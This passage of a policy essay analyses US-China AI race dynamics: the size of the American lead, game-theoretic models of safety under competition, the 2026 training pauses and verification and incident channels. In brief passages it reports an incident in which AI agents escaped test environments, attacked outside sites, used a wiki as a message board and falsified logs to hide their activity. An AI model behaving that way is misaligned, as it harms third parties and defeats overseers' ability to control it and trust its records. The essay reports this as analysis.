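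Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead would allow about half of a one-year delay, so by his figures an American slowdown is not enough unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

If American AI development slowed down, China's might unintentionally slow down too, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that these laboratories, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. They can distill American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training data later for less.

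| American speed | Lead lasts, if China stays at full speed | Lead lasts, if China slows to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters | 28 months | Indefinitely |

The three-quarters figure for China is invented, but it shows how much depends on the follower's reaction. If American developers worked at half speed for 28 months, they would gain a delay of 14 months, which is within the period Amodei hoped for. ChinaTalk concludes that American developers can slow down and keep their lead more easily than many people think. That conclusion depends on its estimate of how much China gains by following being roughly right, and nobody has observed Chinese laboratories working without a leader to follow.

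Others consider even two years far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It responds to Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, which proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles from the essay, including a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over AI research entirely. The American lead is nowhere near as long as the slowdown Lifland wants, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".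 The American lead would therefore limit his fallback plan, as it does Amodei's.

### How large a lead would be enough

If the lead limits how far the United States can slow down, a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also used his essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

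Qian found in Washington that nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian warns that if the implicit answer is always "larger", the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination.

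In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead equal to the enmity towards the rival allows complete safety, and a larger lead adds no further safety. Someone with an enmity of 0.3 needs a lead of 0.3, while someone who considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster needs a lead of 1, the most that cutting safety could change a score. Two officials can therefore agree on the size of the gap but disagree about whether it is large enough, because they disagree about how bad a Chinese success would be, a question CAISI's tests can't settle.

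Measuring the lead differently can also make it look large enough already. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its roughly nine-to-one advantage in computing power. He defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power it uses, while continuing to use AI. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Those figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The American laboratory could then match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

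Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over for running AI (8.5 divided by 0.5). However, this calculation counts the American research only once. If four American companies each used that much compute for research, the ratio would be 14. That is still an enormous advantage, so the argument still holds.

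The argument is weaker if the compute advantage can shrink quickly. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its computing power while the United States can't, and that export controls fail. He also points out that a research lead helps little if a rival can steal the model, and that American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. He treats this as a reason to slow down, since a laboratory that moves more slowly has time to improve its security. An official who believed such thefts were already happening might decide to hurry instead.

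### Decisions that officials justified by the gap

American politicians have cited China's progress both to oppose slowing AI development and to call for speeding it up. In 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues. The Trump administration has since promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. After Kimi K3 appeared to have erased the American lead in July 2026, David Sacks argued against slowing AI down with excessive regulation, NDTV reported.

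Two months later, on 14 September, President Trump gave a different account of the gap. He dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* quotes his reason, "We’re leading China in AI", and reports that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

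Sacks opposed slowing down because he thought the U.S. lead was nearly gone, while Trump opposed it because he thought the United States was ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a comfortable lead allows whoever is ahead to be careful. Trump wanted to protect the lead, whereas Amodei would give up part of it for safety. A better estimate of the gap would probably not have changed Trump's or Sacks's conclusion.

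It is therefore hard to show that perceived parity caused these policies. Sacks said that R1 had proved Trump right to cancel President Biden's AI order, but Trump cancelled it before the alarm over R1, so that alarm can't have been the reason. The belief that China is close may affect whether a policy wins support more than whether someone proposes it.

Export controls are the policy most clearly linked to the gap, because they are meant to widen it. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, that they already have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares this position to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the facts support and closed to contrary evidence. The newsletter objects to Anthropic's certainty, and someone could share that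 objection and still think chip controls are worthwhile.

### The pauses of 2026

Some American companies paused training in the months after K3, so fear of China does not always override caution. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, then cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to a post it published on 31 August.

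Both companies stopped for reasons other than a belief that China had fallen behind. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. Parrack says their other targets included a German software wiki, which they used as a message board, and an Australian statistics portal that was not open to the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. A company in that position has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of a worse incident.

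The pauses fit within Amodei's limit, since they lasted weeks and the measured lead was six months or more. They are evidence that companies will give up a small part of a lead when something has visibly gone wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would give up most of its lead to prevent an accident.

They also count against the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that safety always slows development. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If more careful work would have prevented them, it might not have slowed the company overall. A developer that accepted this would have a reason to be careful even at parity. But the argument covers only precautions that prevent delays. A company may well be able to skip others, such as long studies of a model's motives, without a setback before it finishes.

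Anthropic's commitments follow a similar pattern. It promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that step need not slow its research much. Limits on the rate of progress would slow its research substantially, and Anthropic wants other companies to join in those limits and the government to help.

### A survey experiment and 43 games

Opinion research suggests that the public also becomes less cautious when others are competing. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments to study American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Earlier polls had asked about the weapons without context and found widespread opposition. Horowitz varied the context and found that people were significantly more willing to support developing the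 weapons in scenarios where other countries or armed groups were developing them.

This is good evidence that a rival's programme can raise public support for a programme at home. It doesn't show that the size of the gap matters, since a rival can be developing a weapon while years behind. The respondents also had no budget to spend or war to fight, and public support is only one of the things officials consider.

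In the simulation game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies, which puts players closer to the decision itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer asked the game's three senior facilitators what they had seen.

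The technology firms generally ended up racing one another. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Even then, the players struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other. Players often spied on one another, commonly stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

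The players' teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so several had it at the end rather than a single winner. The players apparently raced anyway. If real developers expected several teams to succeed, they would gain less by finishing a few weeks early and have less reason to take risks to do so.

The game can't show whether parity causes racing, because its designers built it to resemble a race and to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The findings also rest on the recollections of three people who had helped run the games. A fairer test would randomly assign games to start with the two countries level or with one far ahead, then count how often the players cut corners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They do say that running the games made the facilitators more worried about an AI race, but that worry may be due as much to the game's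 design as to real-world conditions.

### Competition among American companies

American developers would have reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. On Artificial Analysis's general index in July 2026, Anthropic led its closest competitor, the American company OpenAI, by one point and China's Moonshot by three.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that removing China from the race might reduce the risk of disaster only slightly. Suppose there are five American teams and one Chinese team, with full enmity, a μ of 1 and no information about capabilities. Each team's safety is then one divided by the number of teams, or about 17%. Without the Chinese team, safety rises to 20%, and the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 80%. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the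 runner-up, whichever country the runner-up comes from.

Those results assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but Anthropic's leaders may well mind a Chinese success much more than an American one. Under the rule of lead divided by enmity, applied to each rival separately, a three-point lead over Moonshot would constrain Anthropic as much as a one-point lead over OpenAI if Anthropic minded a success by Moonshot three times as much as one by OpenAI. Index points are not the model's units of capability, but the comparison shows that a rival slightly further behind can matter just as much if people fear it more.

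Spending gives some indication of which competition mattered more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024, before the alarm over R1, and again in 2025, after it. Growth would probably have sped up if the belief that China was close had been driving the company's pace. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so a response to R1 might appear only later, but the figures fit a company that was already going as fast as it could for commercial reasons.

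The reactions to Amodei's essay also suggest that domestic competition affects the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed it, so the heads of three competing American companies had publicly favoured pacing. But a company that slows down alone still loses customers to the others, whatever China does. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Fear of China matters mainly when the companies ask for that support, because a government that thinks it is in a race with China is less likely to let its companies agree to slow down.

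### Whether it is an arms race

*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 *Time* article by the AI researcher Katja Grace, argues that a country can win an arms race by getting ahead, but that the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. In that case, even a purely self-interested country can be worse off for hurrying.

Numbers from *Racing to the Precipice* illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a careful rival has a 90% chance of building a safe system. A country with an enmity of 0.3 values that outcome at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it should race only if it can win with a safety level above 63%, and otherwise let the rival finish first. A country with an enmity of 1 places no value on the rival's success, so it should race at any safety level above zero. Whether AI is an arms race therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much each side fears the other, as well as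 how close they are.

An arms race also requires both sides to compete. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and its published plans concentrate on spreading AI through industry. If that is right, Americans who believe they are in a race for superintelligence are mistaken about China's aim, whatever the gap between the two countries' models. Acting on that belief might still start such a race, because steps the United States takes for its own safety could make China feel less safe and lead it to respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

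This could happen even with a proposal to slow down, such as Amodei's essay, which asked American companies to go slower and Washington to hold China back. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" intended to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. It added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The newspaper often attacks American policy and its argument is self-interested, but Amodei's third step requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

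Suppose the leader's safety is calculated by dividing its lead by enmity. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and left enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety could rise from 40% to 60%. If the controls also raised enmity to 0.75, safety would stay at 40%.

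## Whether knowing more about a rival's AI reduces the danger

Better information about a rival's AI often reduces the danger, because a government that misjudges its rival may take too few precautions, miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. But it may not help if it shows that the rival is level, and a state that proves what its AI can do may make it easier for others to copy or attack that AI.

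### For and against openness

Better information means fewer false alarms and less planning for the worst case. Estimates of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 run from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. A cautious American planner has to allow for 2.9 million. If China could prove it had only 2 million, that worst case would shrink by nearly a third. The same kind of caution helped start the Manhattan Project. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein as saying later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

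Rivals who want to stop racing need to know whether the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose research creates a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably observe whether others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping another will quit first.

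Openness can increase the danger, depending on what it reveals. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions. News of a rival's progress can also prompt an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state watches a weaker one build a new weapon. The strong state's estimate of how soon the weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. Access that reveals a project's progress may also reveal how to copy or sabotage it.

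### A race with some luck in it

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model to weigh some of these effects against each other. It keeps the measures of capability, safety and enmity from *Racing to the Precipice* but has only two competitors, both states. As before, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and a disaster is more likely the less safety the winner chose.

In the earlier model the team with the higher score always wins. Here a weaker performer can win by luck:

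P(Arden wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))

The *k*s are the two performances, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. If Arden's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 60% of the time when *m* is 2, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows what will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear.

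Luck changes what parity does. Solving the model's equations at full enmity, with both capabilities known, gives these chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | No luck (earlier model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 64% | 80% |
| 0 (parity) | 0% | 67% | 100% |

When *m* is 6 or more, parity is the most dangerous position, because a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 2, the same cut raises it so little that two level states keep full safety. The small risk in that column comes from followers who give up some safety to improve poor odds. Whether it is dangerous for two rivals to know that they are level therefore depends on how much they think a slight advantage would raise their chance of winning.

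Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three information conditions as the earlier model, averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign. Complete ignorance is again never riskier than knowing only one's own capability. Whether revealing the rival's capability is then safer depends on *m*. In the article's main example, with μ (the upper limit on capability) at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

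When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. The incentive to cut safety weakens quickly as luck becomes more important, because close rivals know exactly how little they would gain. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, since they cannot tell whether the race is close. Even when luck plays no part, making capabilities public may create little more danger than keeping them private. With the same μ and enmity, the formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49% in both cases, compared with 20% if no state knows even its own capability.

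The article also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, the 20% rises to 56%, because each state bears all the delay from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version fits AI better in one respect, because a developer can do harm without winning the race, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

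The model assumes that both states know how decisive the race is and that neither chooses what to reveal, which limits what a government can learn from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. In 2023 they warned that hype about language models could raise the risk in this way, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Many developers now expect it much sooner. In the model, that expectation would strengthen the case for secrecy if it is right and create needless danger if it is wrong.

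### Four historical races

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

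The space race is the best-fitting example. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he changed course after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The missile race supports the model only in part. The United States hurried when it believed it was behind, as the model predicts for a state that thinks itself weak. But it did not slow down after learning that it was far ahead. By 1961 American officials knew that the United States had about 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa's case is also hard to interpret. It built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race, but it was never close to the superpowers, and it is hard to say who else would have raced it.

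### Why states hide or show what they can do

Governments decide what to reveal, and a weapon deters only those who know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it when an American bomber sets off to attack.

Some capabilities, however, work only while they are secret. Suppose a navy has learned to track its rival's submarines. If it keeps quiet, the rival will go on bargaining as though its submarines were safe. If it reveals this ability, the rival may change its patrols or build quieter boats, and the advantage may be gone before any war. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines how states handle this trade-off during long peacetime competitions, and reports that most earlier scholarship saw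 few incentives for states to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long find more reason to reveal them, since the political influence gained is useful every year and the war in which the secret would matter may never come.

They expect states to reveal a capability more readily when it can be duplicated, so that losing it would not end the advantage, or when the rival may be unable to find a countermeasure. For example, a navy with three independent ways of tracking submarines can reveal one and still have the other two. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a published exchange, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate another risk of revealing a capability, which is that the technology will spread.

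If Green and Long are right, states display a biased sample of their capabilities, because they hide the ones they could not replace if they lost them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) in which states hide their arms to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

Green and Long wrote about military forces in general, not AI. But Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the point to new technologies, where even showing that something is possible may draw rivals into the race.

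### Whether faster development would bring clarity

Sarah Kreps proposes getting past the uncertainty sooner. She writes in the subtitle of "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the Perry World House collection, that accelerating AGI development "could enhance strategic stability". If most of the danger lies in the years when nobody can tell which states have which capabilities, shortening those years should reduce it.

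Kreps's conclusion holds only if acceleration does not raise the yearly risk too much. In a hypothetical case where each ambiguous year carries a 3% chance of a disastrous miscalculation, the total chance is 26% over ten years and 11% over four. If hurrying raises the yearly chance to 6%, the four-year total is 22%, which is still below the 26% for the slower route. At 9%, the four-year total is 31%, and the slower route is safer. Research on close races gives some reason to fear that acceleration would raise the yearly risk too much.

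Knowing what a rival has may calm a government, but knowing which research will work makes the race more decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and this greater certainty about the physics made them hurry. They spent heavily on the bomb, and in 1945 they went ahead with the first test although some of their scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable.

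### What each measure would reveal

Mazarr proposes restraint, resilience and mutual assurance instead of threats of preventive war. Assurance requires each side to reveal something, which governments can do in several ways.

*Published evaluations* are the easiest way to learn about a rival's AI, because nobody needs the rival's consent to test a model it has released. They can correct a false belief quickly, as the British and American study of Kimi K3 did within a week for beliefs about the model's hacking ability. But tests of released models reveal nothing about unreleased ones, and Washington learns more from them than Beijing does, because the best American models are closed. A government could publish results for its own unreleased models, but that would show rivals what is possible.

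Joint testing could mean sharing testing methods or sharing the models themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Exchanging practices would show how each side decides a model is safe to release, but very little about what its best model can do. It might prevent accidents without revealing that the race is close. The two governments would learn more by testing an unreleased model together, but its developer would have to trust a foreign government with access and might supply a weaker version.

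*Incident channels* let one government tell another that something has gone wrong. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The consultant Paul Triolo describes what a channel would need in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster VOA. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job. Whether the channel survived a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

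Such a channel can be useful even if governments sometimes lie through it. Suppose a fifth of intrusions are deliberate, and governments report 80% of the accidental ones but also falsely report 30% of the deliberate ones as accidents. After a report, the chance that an intrusion was deliberate falls from 20% to 9%. If no report comes, it rises to 47%. The channel would calm some crises but make silence more alarming, which is a problem when a government can't report an accident because it doesn't yet know about it. VOA notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

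Declarations of large computing sites would narrow the range of estimates, and foreign analysts could check them against satellite images and customs records. Their usefulness would depend heavily on the reporting threshold. If governments had to declare only sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei's site at Horinger, with about 81,000, would stay off the list. Five undeclared sites of that size would together have as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Declarations would also not show what the chips were being used for.

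An inspector inside a data centre could count the chips, which satellites cannot do, and with enough access could tell a large training run from a service for customers. That would reduce the false alarms that make deterrence by threat of sabotage risky. The inspector could not see how good the algorithms were or where copies of the finished model had gone. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can measure a stock of uranium, whereas someone can send a copy of a model over a network. An inspector might also learn how to disable the site during a visit thorough enough to be convincing.

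States accept inspection more readily if they get something for it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can enforce itself because a side that cheats loses its benefits. But when the rewards for being ahead are large, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither very small nor very large. A follower that believes it is about to catch up has little reason to sign.

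### The US-China dialogue since September 2026

China and the United States have so far chosen the less revealing measures. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, under the mechanism they use for trade talks.

The next day, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both phrases come from its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's foreign ministry described the same terms but called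 the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. Neither government defined an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the real questions were whether the text covered a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without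 a human being involved".

That understanding provides little information. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do. An officer who approves a machine's target list in three seconds is involved in the decision, and a foreign observer could not distinguish that approval from a careful review.

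Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Perceptions of the gap affect how far the dialogue can go. In the same AFP report, Kyle Chan says that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation, and that the modest results of September may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on. Both can be right, since the country that feels safely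 ahead may be willing to talk even if its rival expects to catch up and waits for better terms.

The two governments have announced nothing that obliges either to disclose what its models can do. Their dialogue may help them handle an accident, but it does not yet help them determine how large the gap in capabilities is. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from November, says both sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were still working out its agenda and participants. It is unclear whether that session took place.
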